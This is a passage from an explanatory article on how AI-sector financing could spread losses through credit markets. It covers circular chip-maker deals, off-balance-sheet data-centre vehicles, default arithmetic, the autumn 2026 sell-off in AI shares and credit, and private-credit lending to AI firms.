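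A chip maker that owns shares in a customer loses more when that customer cuts its orders. In an invented example, a chip maker sells $20 billion of chips a year to one lab and owns $30 billion of its shares. The lab runs short of funding and halves its orders, and its shares lose two-thirds of their value. The chip maker loses $10 billion a year in sales, as any supplier would, and also $20 billion on its shares.

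Chip makers may take a third loss at the same time. According to Yicai's summary of the Federal Reserve's report, they often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller AI companies use as collateral for loans. If too many chips reach the market and prices fall below the guaranteed value, the chip maker has to make up the difference. The Federal Reserve concludes that these firms may be much more exposed to a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

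AMD, another chip maker, gave OpenAI warrants on up to 160 million AMD shares as part of an agreement to use AMD's chips. Warrants are rights to buy shares at a set price, so OpenAI, the customer, gains if its supplier's share price rises. A fall in that price would make the warrants less valuable, possibly just when OpenAI was looking for cash.

Suppliers have long lent customers money to buy their products. Boeing finances purchases of its aircraft, as Goswami points out, and such lending is reasonable if the airline then earns enough from passengers. Circular deals also seem to be a limited part of the business of Nvidia, the largest chip maker. Goldman Sachs estimated that they could account for up to 15% of its revenue by 2027. Nvidia could lose all of that revenue and still be a very large company, which is why chip makers are near the top of the table.

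Estimates suggest that OpenAI depends more on outside investors than on its suppliers. Goswami cites an analysis in which OpenAI's own revenue and vendor financing together cover only 17% of its operating costs, while outside funding covers 75%. Most of the money therefore comes from investors who could stop providing it, rather than circulating between OpenAI and its suppliers.

### How the BIS counted circular deals

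A graph in the BIS chapter divides the AI sector's financial commitments into circular and "arm's length", with separate bars for AI labs, hyperscalers and chip makers. It distinguishes spending from revenue, and its scale goes up to $800 billion. The chapter describes circular deals and outsourced data centres together as a "sizeable share" of the sector's financing and future revenue, but gives no percentage.

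BIS economists compiled the figures from company announcements and from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They supplemented these with reporting and estimates from Bloomberg, CNBC and The Wall Street Journal. The graph shows multi-year commitments that companies had announced by April 2026.

An announced commitment in the graph may be a binding contract or a plan that depends on later agreements, and press reports do not always make clear which. The totals cover several years, so they are not comparable with a single year's revenue. The same deal can also appear twice, as spending by a lab and as revenue for its supplier, so adding all the bars would overstate the money involved.

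The note under the graph defines circular financing as hyperscalers taking stakes in AI labs in return for the labs' purchase commitments. The chapter's main text also counts stakes bought by chip makers and stakes in neoclouds. If the economists applied the note's definition strictly, a deal like Nvidia's with OpenAI would count as arm's length, and the graph would understate how much of the financing is circular.

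### What the AI labs have promised to buy

OpenAI announced about $1 trillion of infrastructure commitments during 2025, when its revenue was running at roughly $20 billion a year. The commitments included $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and several multi-billion-dollar agreements with CoreWeave.

Anthropic's $895 billion is a firmer number because it comes from the company's stock-market filing of November 2026. It equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. As an illustration, if the payments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe almost $90 billion a year.

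A company whose revenue has grown twelvefold in a year could reach $90 billion soon. But it would need more than that, because it also has to pay its staff and other costs outside these contracts. A lab that grows slowly from now on would have to raise new money from investors, renegotiate its contracts, or break them.

The risk for credit markets lies mainly with the companies that supply computing power under these agreements. A lab that cannot pay for its computing power is not defaulting on a bond, but its supplier may have issued bonds to buy the chips. Microsoft could absorb the loss of a large customer, but a neocloud that borrowed on the basis of one contract might not be able to.

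Lenders also have little reason to expect a public rescue. In November 2025 Friar said she would like the US government to guarantee data-centre financing. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied the same day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

### Borrowing through a separate company

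A hyperscaler can use a data centre without buying it or taking on the debt that finances it. The BIS described the usual arrangement in its March box. Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) names Meta as one of the companies that popularised it.

The arrangement starts with a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one or more data centres. Investors put in some of the money as shareholders, and the hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake. The vehicle borrows the rest, typically by selling debt privately to insurers, private-credit funds and other institutions.

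The hyperscaler then signs a long lease or a contract to buy the centre's computing capacity. Its payments cover the interest on the vehicle's debt. The hyperscaler's accounts show annual expenses instead of a large initial investment, and most of the debt stays with the vehicle.

Lenders may still worry that the hyperscaler will leave or that the building will lose value. The hyperscaler can reassure them with a guarantee. One common kind, a residual value guarantee, requires the hyperscaler to pay if the property is worth less than an agreed sum on a set date. The guarantee can give the vehicle's debt an investment-grade rating even though the vehicle has no other business.

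Banks provide the last element, a funding line, which is a promise to lend to the vehicle when it asks. The vehicle can use the line to pay builders before any rent comes in, or to replace debt that falls due at a bad time. The promise also means a bank may have to lend more to a data centre just when other lenders are refusing to.

The BIS calls the result "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler's obligations work much like debt but mostly do not appear as debt in its accounts.

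Alphabet's accounts contain several of these elements. Hudson Labs, which collects such disclosures from company filings, lists $85.2 billion of future payments on leases, mainly for data centres, that had not begun by 30 June 2026. That is double the $42.6 billion at the end of September 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet had also promised $860 million of further funding to vehicles whose debts it does not include in its own accounts, and had guaranteed some obligations of other companies that were building data centres and power supplies. It reported a maximum exposure to loss of $6.5 billion.

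Chip makers also give guarantees, and theirs can be larger. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus owned by the developer SB Energy. According to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Nvidia must pay if specified tenants become insolvent or fail to make up missed payments. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins and shrinks over 20 years. Lenders to the campus can therefore rely on Nvidia's credit as well as the tenants'. But tenants are most likely to fail during an AI slump, when Nvidia's own sales would also be falling.

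### What the $3 trillion figure contains

According to the Federal Reserve's November report, the seven largest AI firms have more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Over $1 trillion is for leases that the firms have signed but that have not started. Over $2 trillion is for residual value guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, the latter of which require a customer to pay for goods or capacity even if it does not use them.

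Cape Fear Advisors reconstructed the $3 trillion figure from the seven firms' filings and found that most of it was the firms' own leases and orders, not hidden loans. Guarantees for other companies made up about 4%. A company that has to pay for chips it ordered will at least receive them, but one that has to pay out on a guarantee may get little in return.

The sum is also undiscounted, so it counts a payment due in 15 years at its full amount. The Federal Reserve says these obligations are not directly comparable with debt.

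Other totals measure different things. In February 2026, analysts at Moody's counted $662 billion of commitments that were not yet on the balance sheets of five hyperscalers, equal to 113% of the companies' adjusted debt. One of the analysts, David Gonzales, told Fortune that the liability was still to come, because the companies had not yet received the services that would create it. In August, Fortune (2026) mentioned a tally of "hidden borrowing" that had reached $1.65 trillion. EconoTimes reports that the Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, a figure that includes ordinary debt. Because the definitions differ, these figures do not show a sixfold rise within a year.

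Large commitments by strong companies partly reduce the risk that losses will spread in the way the BIS describes. If Microsoft leases a building and cannot leave the lease, the developer can pay its lenders even if Microsoft has no use for the building. The loss falls on Microsoft's shareholders, who can bear it. The Federal Reserve similarly says that such contracts let companies with strong credit support projects with weaker credit. How much protection lenders have depends on the conditions under which the tenant may leave.

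### Exit clauses

According to the BIS chapter, hyperscalers' long leases contain "embedded exit clauses", and the terms are typically poorly disclosed. An exit clause lets a tenant end the lease early, perhaps on a fixed date or after paying a fee. If a tenant can leave a 15-year lease after five years, the lease guarantees only five years of rent, plus any fee. If the building's debt lasts 15 years, its lenders depend on the tenant staying or another moving in.

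In an invented example, a vehicle owns a data centre and owes $8 billion at 7%, so it pays $0.56 billion a year in interest. That rate is realistic, because investment-grade bonds for US data-centre projects were yielding as much as 7.2% in October 2026, according to 董. After running costs, the hyperscaler's rent leaves the vehicle $0.9 billion a year, which is 1.6 times the interest.

The hyperscaler then uses its exit clause, and the vehicle re-lets the building at half the rent. It now receives $0.45 billion a year, 0.8 times the interest it owes. This leaves it $0.11 billion short each year, before it repays any of the $8 billion. The rent would still cover the interest if it fell by no more than about 38%.

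The building has also lost value. Buyers who want a 9% yearly return would have paid $10 billion for it at the old rent, enough to repay the $8 billion debt and leave $2 billion for the shareholders. At the new rent they would pay $5 billion, so the shareholders have lost everything, and the lenders would recover only $5 billion if they forced a sale.

A residual value guarantee would shift some of the loss from the lenders to the hyperscaler. If the hyperscaler had promised to make up any shortfall below $7 billion, it would pay $2 billion on leaving, and the lenders would lose $1 billion instead of $3 billion. The guarantee would also make leaving less attractive, because the hyperscaler would have to weigh that payment against the rent it would save.

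A vehicle can get into trouble even if the tenant stays. If its debt falls due when lenders are nervous and it has to refinance the $8 billion at 10%, interest rises to $0.8 billion and the original rent covers it only 1.1 times. The BIS box lists this channel under "refinancing pressures". The vehicle could gain time by drawing on a bank funding line, but it would then owe the bank that money.

The tenant is most likely to leave when computing power is plentiful, which is also when a replacement would pay the least. Lenders who assume the owner can always re-let the building at about the old rent are therefore likely to underestimate their losses. Outside investors can rarely check this assumption because they don't know when the tenant can leave or what fee it would owe.

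### Pledging the same asset more than once

The BIS adds that poor disclosure creates a risk of "the same asset being pledged multiple times". A borrower pledges an asset by giving a lender the right to take and sell it after a default. Several lenders can properly share such a claim if each knows about the others and they agree on who gets paid first, but there is a danger if a lender thinks it is the only one with a claim.

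A borrower could pledge chips worth $1 billion to two lenders that each lend $700 million without knowing of the other. If the borrower defaults and the chips sell for $600 million, the two lenders together lose $800 million, whereas a single lender would have lost $100 million. If the law puts one lender first, that lender takes all the proceeds and the other gets nothing. The lenders may also spend months in court disputing who comes first, while the chips go out of date.

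Discovering one such case could do more damage than the loss itself, because every lender with similar collateral would want to know whether its own claim was valid. But the BIS gives no example from AI finance, names no borrower and cites no loan document. The risk is a possibility, supported by weaker evidence than the leases and guarantees that companies report in their filings.

Lenders with different borrowers and separate collateral can all depend on the same AI lab paying its bills. A neocloud might borrow against its chips and its contract with the lab. The developer that rents it the building might borrow against the neocloud's rent, and a contractor might borrow because it expects to build the next one.

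## Share and credit prices: how a fall in AI shares could make borrowing dearer

The fourth link in the chain is from falling shares to more expensive credit. The BIS explains in a one-sentence endnote that when a firm's valuation falls, its net worth (its assets minus its debts) falls too, and it becomes more likely to default. Lenders follow share prices because they give a daily, if erratic, estimate of that net worth. Share prices are also public, whereas few lenders can read the lease behind a data centre.

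### Why default becomes likelier

Suppose a company has assets worth 100 and debts of 60. Its shares are worth roughly the difference, 40. Suppose also that the value of its assets has no upward or downward trend and a volatility of 25% a year, which means that in about two years out of three it ends the year within roughly 25% of where it started. The company is in trouble if its assets end the year worth less than the 60 it owes.

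The economist Robert Merton set out this way of looking at corporate debt in 1974. In its simplest form, the calculation divides the natural logarithm of the ratio of assets to debts by the volatility. Here that is ln(100/60) ÷ 0.25, so the company is about 2.04 standard deviations from default. A normally distributed quantity falls at least that far below its average about 2% of the time, so the chance of default is about 2%.

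Investors then lose confidence in the company's prospects, and the value of its assets falls to 80. The same calculation gives ln(80/60) ÷ 0.25, or 1.15 standard deviations, and a chance of default of about 12%. The company is now about six times as likely to default, even though it has not borrowed any more. The table repeats the calculation for other falls in value.

| Assets | Shares | Fall in shares | Chance that assets end the year below the debt |
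|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | none | 2% |
| 95 | 35 | 12.5% | 3% |
| 90 | 30 | 25% | 5% |
| 80 | 20 | 50% | 12% |
| 70 | 10 | 75% | 27% |

When a company's assets lose value, its shares fall by a larger percentage because its debt stays the same size. The risk to lenders rises faster as the gap between the value of the assets and the debt narrows. A 12.5% fall in the shares adds about one percentage point to the chance of default, while a deepening of the fall from 50% to 75% adds almost 15 points.

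If lenders lose 40% of what they are owed when a borrower defaults, they need a spread of about 0.8 percentage points a year to break even on a 2% risk of default, and nearly five points on a 12% risk. They may want a higher spread than that, because bad news usually makes a company's value both lower and less certain. If volatility rose from 25% to 35% while assets fell to 80, the chance of default would be about 21%.

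If a company has debts of 30 instead of 60, its chance of default stays below one in 10,000 even after its assets fall from 100 to 80. Shares in a company with little debt, such as Microsoft, can therefore fall sharply without giving its bondholders much reason to worry, but a similar fall in the value of a heavily indebted neocloud is dangerous for everyone who has lent to it.

In practice, a company usually defaults because it lacks the cash to make a payment when it is due. It can run out of cash while its assets are still worth more than its debts, or survive for years after they are worth less.

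### From AI companies to other borrowers

A fall in Nvidia's share price could raise a supermarket chain's borrowing costs only indirectly, because it does not reduce the chain's assets. The chain's own shares may fall because investors expect a recession or are selling whatever they can. Or bond investors who have lost money on AI companies may demand higher returns for taking any kind of risk, including risks that have not changed.

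To support the claim about companies in general, the BIS plotted monthly returns on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, against changes in US corporate bond spreads from January 1997 to May 2026. It did this separately for investment-grade bonds and for high-yield or "junk" bonds, which are rated below investment grade. Spreads tended to rise in months when shares fell, and the connection was stronger for high-yield bonds. We would expect this from Merton's arithmetic, since high-yield companies generally have thinner cushions.

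October 2008 and March 2020 are at the edge of the plot. The S&P 500 fell by about 17% in October 2008 and by more than 12% in March 2020, and credit spreads jumped in both months.

The pattern does not establish that falling shares cause spreads to widen. In March 2020, news that much of the world economy was closing down cut expected profits and raised expected defaults in the same few days, so shares and credit spreads would both have moved even if bond investors had ignored share prices. Causation can also run the other way, when lenders pull back and shares fall because companies can no longer finance themselves. Movements within the same month do not show which came first, and the BIS publishes no estimate that separates these explanations.

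The historical pattern may also fit an AI bust poorly. The 30 largest companies now make up 56% of the S&P 500's value, so a 15% fall in their shares would lower the index by more than 8% even if the other 470 companies' shares did not move. In 1997, a fall of that size would more probably have reflected bad news for companies across the economy. But AI companies have also become a much larger part of the bond market, so bond investors have more reason to care about AI shares than they did three years ago.

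A fall in the price of Oracle's bonds, for example, could affect other borrowers. In July 2026 Oracle accounted for about $117 billion of the bonds in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade companies, more than any other company outside finance, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. Many funds measure their results against that index, so they own Oracle's debt whatever their managers think of AI. When those bonds fall in price, the funds lose money, and if their investors withdraw, the funds may have to sell the bonds of companies that have nothing to do with data centres.

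### What investors were paying in mid-2026

An implied growth rate is the growth in earnings that would justify a share's current price. If investors want a return of 8% a year and a company pays out 1% of its share price in dividends, they need the dividend to grow by 7% a year indefinitely. If they come to expect growth of only 6%, they need a dividend worth 2% of the price, so the price has to halve if the dividend is unchanged. In practice, investors allow for growth that slows over time, which softens the effect, but the share prices of companies with high expected growth are still very sensitive to small changes in that expectation.

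BIS economists made a more careful version of this calculation for the 30 largest companies in each of the main US, European and Japanese indices, using prices from 26 March 2026. They compared the results with each company's median earnings growth since 2003. The implied growth rates often exceeded even the fast growth that some technology companies had achieved in their relatively short histories. The BIS points out that such growth is harder to repeat when a company is already very large, partly because less of the market is left for it to win.

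High prices do not necessarily mean that investors expect high growth, though. Investors who would accept a return of 7% instead of 8% need growth of only 6% to justify the same price. The BIS has some evidence that investors have been accepting less. The Sharpe ratios (return above the riskless rate, divided by volatility) of the 30 largest US shares were markedly lower from 2021 to early 2026 than from 2014 to 2019, which the BIS takes as a sign of complacency.

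That inference is weaker than the one about growth. If the economists calculated the ratios from past returns, as their description suggests, the ratios measure what investors earned, which may be less than they expected. The later period also includes 2022, when rising interest rates brought share prices down. Still, shares that are expensive because investors accept little extra return for risk can fall if investors become more cautious, even without bad news about AI.

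Credit prices had barely moved by then. The BIS averaged the cost of five-year credit default swaps (CDS) on 14 AI-related firms rated BBB or better, including Alphabet, Nvidia, Oracle, the Chinese company Tencent and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. The average had risen by less than 20 basis points since the start of 2025.

A simple average can hide a large rise in one company's CDS price. If one company's price rose by 140 basis points and the other 13 stayed the same, the average would rise by only 10. The sample was also limited to companies with a BBB rating, which excluded the weakest borrowers, including CoreWeave. Oracle's CDS had already reached 198 basis points on 27 March, and it closed slightly above that on 17 July. The week before, S&P Global had cut Oracle to BBB-, one step above junk, saying that it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would have to spend on AI before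 earning anything back.

### Can shareholders and lenders both be right?

In Merton's model, a high share price means a large equity cushion protecting lenders, so a company with very expensive shares should be able to borrow cheaply. Yet private lenders were charging AI companies ordinary spreads despite the sector's high share prices, which Aldasoro and colleagues took as a sign that either the lenders or the shareholders were mistaken.

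Two companies can also carry the same credit risk but have very different share values, because lenders are owed a fixed amount and shareholders get whatever is left. Imagine that each company owes 50 and has a one-in-ten chance of failing and being worth only 20, which would cost its lenders 30. Success would make the first company worth 90 and the second worth 250. Their lenders face the same risk and should charge the same spread, but the first company's shares are worth 36 on average and the second company's are worth 180.

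A company can have a very large upside and an ordinary risk of failure, so equal spreads do not by themselves show that anyone has made a mistake. The comparison is also between different groups of companies. The high valuations are mainly those of very large listed companies, while the borrowers in the private-loan data are mostly much smaller firms in AI, big data and cloud computing.

A narrower worry remains. If the shares are expensive because investors put the chance of failure at one in ten when it is really three in ten, shareholders and lenders have made the same mistake and will discover it together. The second company's shares would then be worth 140 instead of 180, a fall of 22%, and its lenders' expected losses would triple. Lenders who take comfort from a high share price are therefore relying on an estimate of the chance of failure that they and the shareholders may both have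 got wrong.

### Household spending

A fall in AI shares can also affect other companies through their customers. The BIS notes that the value of US households' shares has more than doubled relative to their income since 2010.

The BIS expects a crash to reduce spending more than in the past, but does not estimate by how much. As a rough illustration, suppose households own shares worth twice their yearly after-tax income, in line with the BIS's graph, and share prices fall by 20%. Households would lose wealth equivalent to 40% of a year's income. If they cut their yearly spending by three cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by 1.2% of income. If their shares were worth only one year's income, as around 2010, the same crash would reduce spending by 0.6% of income.

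That would noticeably hurt the economy, but would not by itself amount to a severe recession. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because wealthy households own most shares and can lose a lot of money without changing how they live. A fall that lasts a few weeks may not affect spending at all. Furman estimated that higher share prices during the data-centre boom had added about 0.3% to US output, which suggests a smaller effect, although that figure covers only the share wealth that came from the boom.

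Households outside the United States would also lose money. US companies make up about 64% of the MSCI Global index, so a 20% fall in US shares would take nearly 13% off the value of a fund that tracks it, even if share prices elsewhere did not change.

Lower spending then feeds back into credit. A restaurant chain or car maker with fewer customers earns less, its value falls and its lenders become more cautious, as in Merton's arithmetic. This effect takes months, since shoppers react more slowly than traders, but it is the clearest reason why a bust confined to AI at first could make lending riskier even to companies with no connection to the technology.

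### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Four months after the BIS published its warning, AI shares fell sharply. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the US midterm elections, and many of the winning candidates had promised to limit data centre construction. On 5 November the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4%, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 (*美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积*, 2026). The broader Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026).

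The Nasdaq Composite had not recovered a month later. It stood at 24,187 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Chip makers did worse, with the PHLX index of their shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

#### CoreWeave and Oracle

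Bond investors were losing confidence in the most indebted AI companies well before the election. CoreWeave had sold $2.75 billion of bonds in April at 9.75% interest. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) reports that they were trading at 81 cents on the dollar on 14 October. At that price a buyer would earn more than 15% a year. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% the same day.

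A fall in the price of existing bonds doesn't raise the company's interest costs until it has to borrow again, because it still pays 9.75% on them. Replacing the $2.75 billion at 15% would raise the yearly interest from about $268 million to more than $410 million. David Royal, the chief investment officer of the financial firm Thrivent, told MarketWatch that a company "can't refinance it at 15%". CoreWeave replied that its order backlog more than covered its debts.

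The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose from about 547 basis points at the end of June to 881 on 12 October. A few days later it was above 1,000, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. Oracle's CDS price reached a record of 288 basis points, which meant that insuring $100 of its debt cost $2.88 a year. The CDS price for SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that has put large sums into AI, reached 424. CDS prices for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also set records, at far lower levels.

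*The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default Just Hit Record* (Duprey, 2026) reported that the cost of insuring each company's debt set another record in late November, after the share crash. On 4 December the price of this insurance for Oracle, measured by its credit default swap (CDS) spread, rose by a further 21 basis points to 384.87, according to Markit data in 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026). Oracle's shares fell by 7.8% after reports that OpenAI, one of its largest customers, had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 were yielding as much as 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

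Dividing a CDS price by the fraction of the debt that lenders would lose in a default gives a rough yearly chance of default. If they would lose 60%, a price of 385 basis points implies a chance of about 6.4% a year, or roughly 27% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance charge for bearing risk as well as for expected losses. Still, the price in July implied only about half the chance that 385 basis points does.

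Oracle's shares and credit moved together, for a reason that fits the BIS's account. Bad news about an AI lab's revenue made Oracle, which builds data centres, look riskier to its shareholders and lenders on the same day.

#### New bond sales

Stronger companies kept borrowing. In the week before the election results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle sold a combined $67 billion of bonds, bringing their total for the year to $296 billion. Microsoft alone raised more than $25 billion, in its first dollar bond sale since 2017. Goldman Sachs had thought Microsoft would not need to borrow until the end of the quarter at the earliest.

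Goldman's credit strategist Amanda Lynam, whose analysis 华尔街见闻 summarises, attributed the rush partly to the companies' negative free cash flow and partly to their wish to raise money for 2027 while they could. Meta had similarly told investors in October that it was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years and wanted to secure the money before competitors used up the available sources.

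Buyers demanded higher yields because these companies were borrowing so quickly. An issuer usually has to offer a slightly higher yield on a new bond than its existing bonds provide, and the difference is called the new-issue concession. In early November the concession on AI-related bonds averaged about 18 basis points, against less than seven for other companies' bonds. AI companies had paid an average of about eight since the start of 2025. On a bond of $25 billion, a concession of 18 basis points costs $45 million a year, which is a small sum for a company the size of Microsoft.

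In September, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that investors were cautious about AI companies' bonds but were bidding eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms. In that month, at least, bond investors who were nervous about AI still had to put their money somewhere and moved it towards other borrowers, the opposite of what the BIS feared.

In October, however, unsettled markets led the Export-Import Bank of Korea to postpone a bond sale in yen, as 杨 reports in *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高，AI融资潮冲击信用市场* (2026). The bank is a state-owned lender with no part in the data-centre race, so the delay is a small example of AI-related borrowing making it harder for others to borrow. AI was only one of the causes, though, as oil prices were rising and France was in political turmoil at the time.

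#### Spreads for companies in general

Spreads for ordinary companies moved much less than Oracle's. EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026) reports that investment-grade spreads rose by 11 basis points while the S&P 500 fell by nearly 10% from peak to trough. Even after that rise, spreads were lower than they had been for about three-quarters of the time since the 2008 crisis. A company borrowing $500 million would pay an extra $550,000 a year, which is too little to make it cancel plans for a factory.

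The table compares broad spreads with the two companies' CDS prices, all in basis points. The broad figures for March and 4 November come from Lynam's report for Goldman Sachs, as summarised by 华尔街见闻. The other broad figures come from 杨, MarketWatch and EconoTimes. The compilers used different data providers, so small differences between columns mean little.

| | Earlier in 2026 | Mid to late October | November and December |
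|---|---|---|---|
| US investment-grade bonds | 93 (March high) | 87 | about 89 (4 November) |
| US high-yield bonds | 335 (March high) | 316 | about 324 (4 November) |
| CCC bonds | 904 (early May) | 1,267 | above 1,200 (late November) |
| Oracle CDS | 198 (mid-July) | 288 | 385 (4 December) |
| CoreWeave CDS | 547 (end of June) | above 1,000 | |

The 4 November figures for investment-grade and high-yield spreads are from the day before the crash. Lynam expected both spreads to rise slightly above their March highs by early December. Even then, investment-grade spreads would have been well below their ten-year average of about 109 basis points.

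CCC bonds, issued by companies near the bottom of the rating scale, are the worrying exception. Their spread rose by more than three and a half percentage points between early May and mid-October. A company refinancing $500 million would pay about $18 million a year in extra interest, which could well decide whether it survives. Some of these borrowers are connected to AI, and EconoTimes mentions distressed AI-linked debt with estimated default probabilities above 60%. But the CCC market includes weak companies from many industries.

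The rise in CCC spreads was probably not the start of the tightening that the BIS described. Most of it took place before mid-October, and the Nasdaq set its record in October, so a fall in AI shares cannot have caused most of the rise.

Borrowing had become dearer for companies in every industry, mainly because of inflation and the Federal Reserve's response to it, the other trigger the BIS warned about. In September the Fed raised its benchmark rate for the first time since 2023, and by mid-October the yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5.2%. The average high-yield borrower was paying about 8.1%. Only 3.2 percentage points of that was the credit spread, and the rest was roughly what the US government would have paid. Higher rates hurt companies with weak finances most, because much of what they earn already goes on interest.

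#### A boom can widen spreads too

The order of events in October also suggests that companies' large fundraising plans can widen credit spreads, a cause that the BIS's chain leaves out. On 22 October the average spread on investment-grade company bonds worldwide reached 129 basis points, the widest since May 2025. Investors had just learned how much Meta planned to raise, and SpaceX was seeking $40 billion to buy Nvidia's chips. Both companies had reported better results than analysts expected.

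Investors were asking for higher spreads even though AI companies' profits were strong, because those companies wanted to sell so many bonds. Travis King, who manages US investment-grade bonds at Voya Investment Management, said good results from technology companies might only lead them to expand their spending plans further. In that case, news that lifted AI shares would also widen spreads and hurt bondholders, whereas spreads usually narrow when share prices rise.

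Opinions differed on how far this would go. Lakshmanan R of the research firm CreditSights saw the beginning of a more lasting repricing of credit risk. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson, an asset manager, thought investors could absorb close to $1 trillion of AI-related debt in 2027, with some turbulence. Lynam's forecast is lower but covers fewer borrowers. It consists of $440 billion of bonds from the hyperscalers and about $300 billion of financing for individual projects.

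If AI companies borrow on that scale, other borrowers may have to pay more even if the boom continues. Companies outside AI were paying only small concessions in November, which suggests that this had hardly begun.

#### How much the sell-off tested

Credit prices followed share prices at the most indebted AI companies, and sometimes moved first, but they barely changed at sound companies elsewhere. This is evidence against the idea that a fall in AI shares automatically makes credit scarce, and so is the market's response to US tariffs in 2025. World share prices fell by 19% when the tariffs were announced that April, about twice the S&P 500's fall in the autumn of 2026, yet corporate spreads narrowed over 2025 and companies sold large amounts of bonds.

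But the autumn fall was too small to be a good guide to a real bust. In the worked example, a 12.5% drop in a company's shares, about the size of the fall in the Nasdaq, raised its chance of default only from 2% to 3%. The typical investment-grade company has less debt than the one in the example, and its shares probably fell by less. Merton's arithmetic therefore predicts almost no change in its spread, which is what happened. The same arithmetic predicts a far larger change after a fall of 50%. The two extremes in the BIS's plot come from declines several times as deep as the autumn one. The S&P 500 lost about a third of its value in early 2020 and more than half between 2007 and 2009.

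The sell-off also tested the effect of falling prices without the collapse in spending that is expected to accompany them. Hyperscalers were still raising their capex plans, contractors still had work, and developers' tenants were still paying rent. Investors had marked down AI companies before any large borrower in the supply chain had lost its income.

A downgrade of Oracle's debt to junk could be a harder test. Funds that may hold only investment-grade bonds would have to sell, and the smaller high-yield market would have to absorb the debt of one of the largest borrowers in the world. To buy it, high-yield investors would have to sell other bonds or pass over new ones, which would make borrowing dearer for the companies that issue them. A cut by S&P Global alone might not force these sales, since bond indices generally combine the ratings of several agencies.

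## Private-credit loan data: how losses could reach other borrowers and banks

Most small and mid-sized companies never sell bonds, so a downgrade of Oracle would not directly change what they pay to borrow. Many borrow from private-credit funds instead. In the last step of the chain of events the BIS describes, these funds come under strain and lend less, including to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

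The funds lend enough that such a cutback would be noticeable. The Financial Stability Board's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) estimates that such loans totaled $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, close to the size of the high-yield bond market. The Board is an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

### How a private-credit fund works

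An asset manager sets up a private-credit fund and chooses the borrowers. Pension funds, insurers and other large investors promise money in advance, and the manager collects it as companies to lend to are found. Private-equity firms own many of these companies. Estimates collected by the Financial Stability Board put a typical borrower's debts at five to six times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Borrowers with a credit rating are usually rated around single B, well below investment grade.

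Many funds also borrow from banks, which magnifies their investors' gains and losses. If a fund lends out $100 million from investors and $50 million from a bank, and the loans lose 10% of their value, the investors lose $15 million, or 15% of their money.

A private loan has no market price, so the manager has to estimate its value, often only once a quarter. The manager usually does this by discounting the payments the fund expects to receive. A five-year loan of $100 million that pays 10% a year is worth $100 million if lenders want a return of 10%, but only about $93 million if they want 12%. The manager has considerable freedom in choosing the discount rate, and may be tempted to spread a loss over several quarters.

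Missed payments can also take a long time to show up. Some contracts let a borrower add interest to its debt instead of paying it in cash, and borrowers do this in about 12% of loans. Lenders may also rewrite a loan to prevent a default. One study cited by the Financial Stability Board found an outright default rate of about 1%, or about 5% including these rescues. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Credit Funds Redemption Restrictions* reports a 5.8% default rate from one rating agency and says some observers expect 8%.

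Most private-credit funds are closed-end, so investors cannot take their money out until the fund ends, typically after four to eight years. Investors such as pension funds therefore cannot force the manager to sell loans by withdrawing in a panic.

Business development companies (BDCs) are US investment companies that lend mainly to small and mid-sized firms. The two main types are listed and non-traded. An investor who wants to leave a listed BDC sells the shares to someone else on the stock exchange, which may lower the share price but takes no money out of the BDC. An investor in a non-traded BDC sells the shares back to the BDC, which has to provide the cash. Non-traded BDCs typically limit these withdrawals to 5% of their assets a quarter.

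Investors in a non-traded BDC have a reason to leave early if they think its loans are worth less than it reports. Suppose a BDC values its holdings at $1 billion when buyers would pay only $930 million. If the owners of a fifth of the shares sell them back at the reported value, they take $200 million. The remaining investors have $730 million, or about 91 cents per dollar of reported value, instead of the 93 cents they would have had if nobody had left.

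### What AI borrowers pay

In their January bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues compared private-credit loans to AI firms with loans to other companies, using records from PitchBook, which collects data on private markets. They counted a borrower as an AI firm if PitchBook listed it under "Artificial Intelligence", "Big Data" or "Cloud Tech". Loans to these firms had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit.

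| | AI firms | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan | $169 million | $90 million |
| Spread over the benchmark rate | 6.2 percentage points | 6.1 percentage points |
| Time to maturity | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Share of loans with collateral | 46% | 48% |

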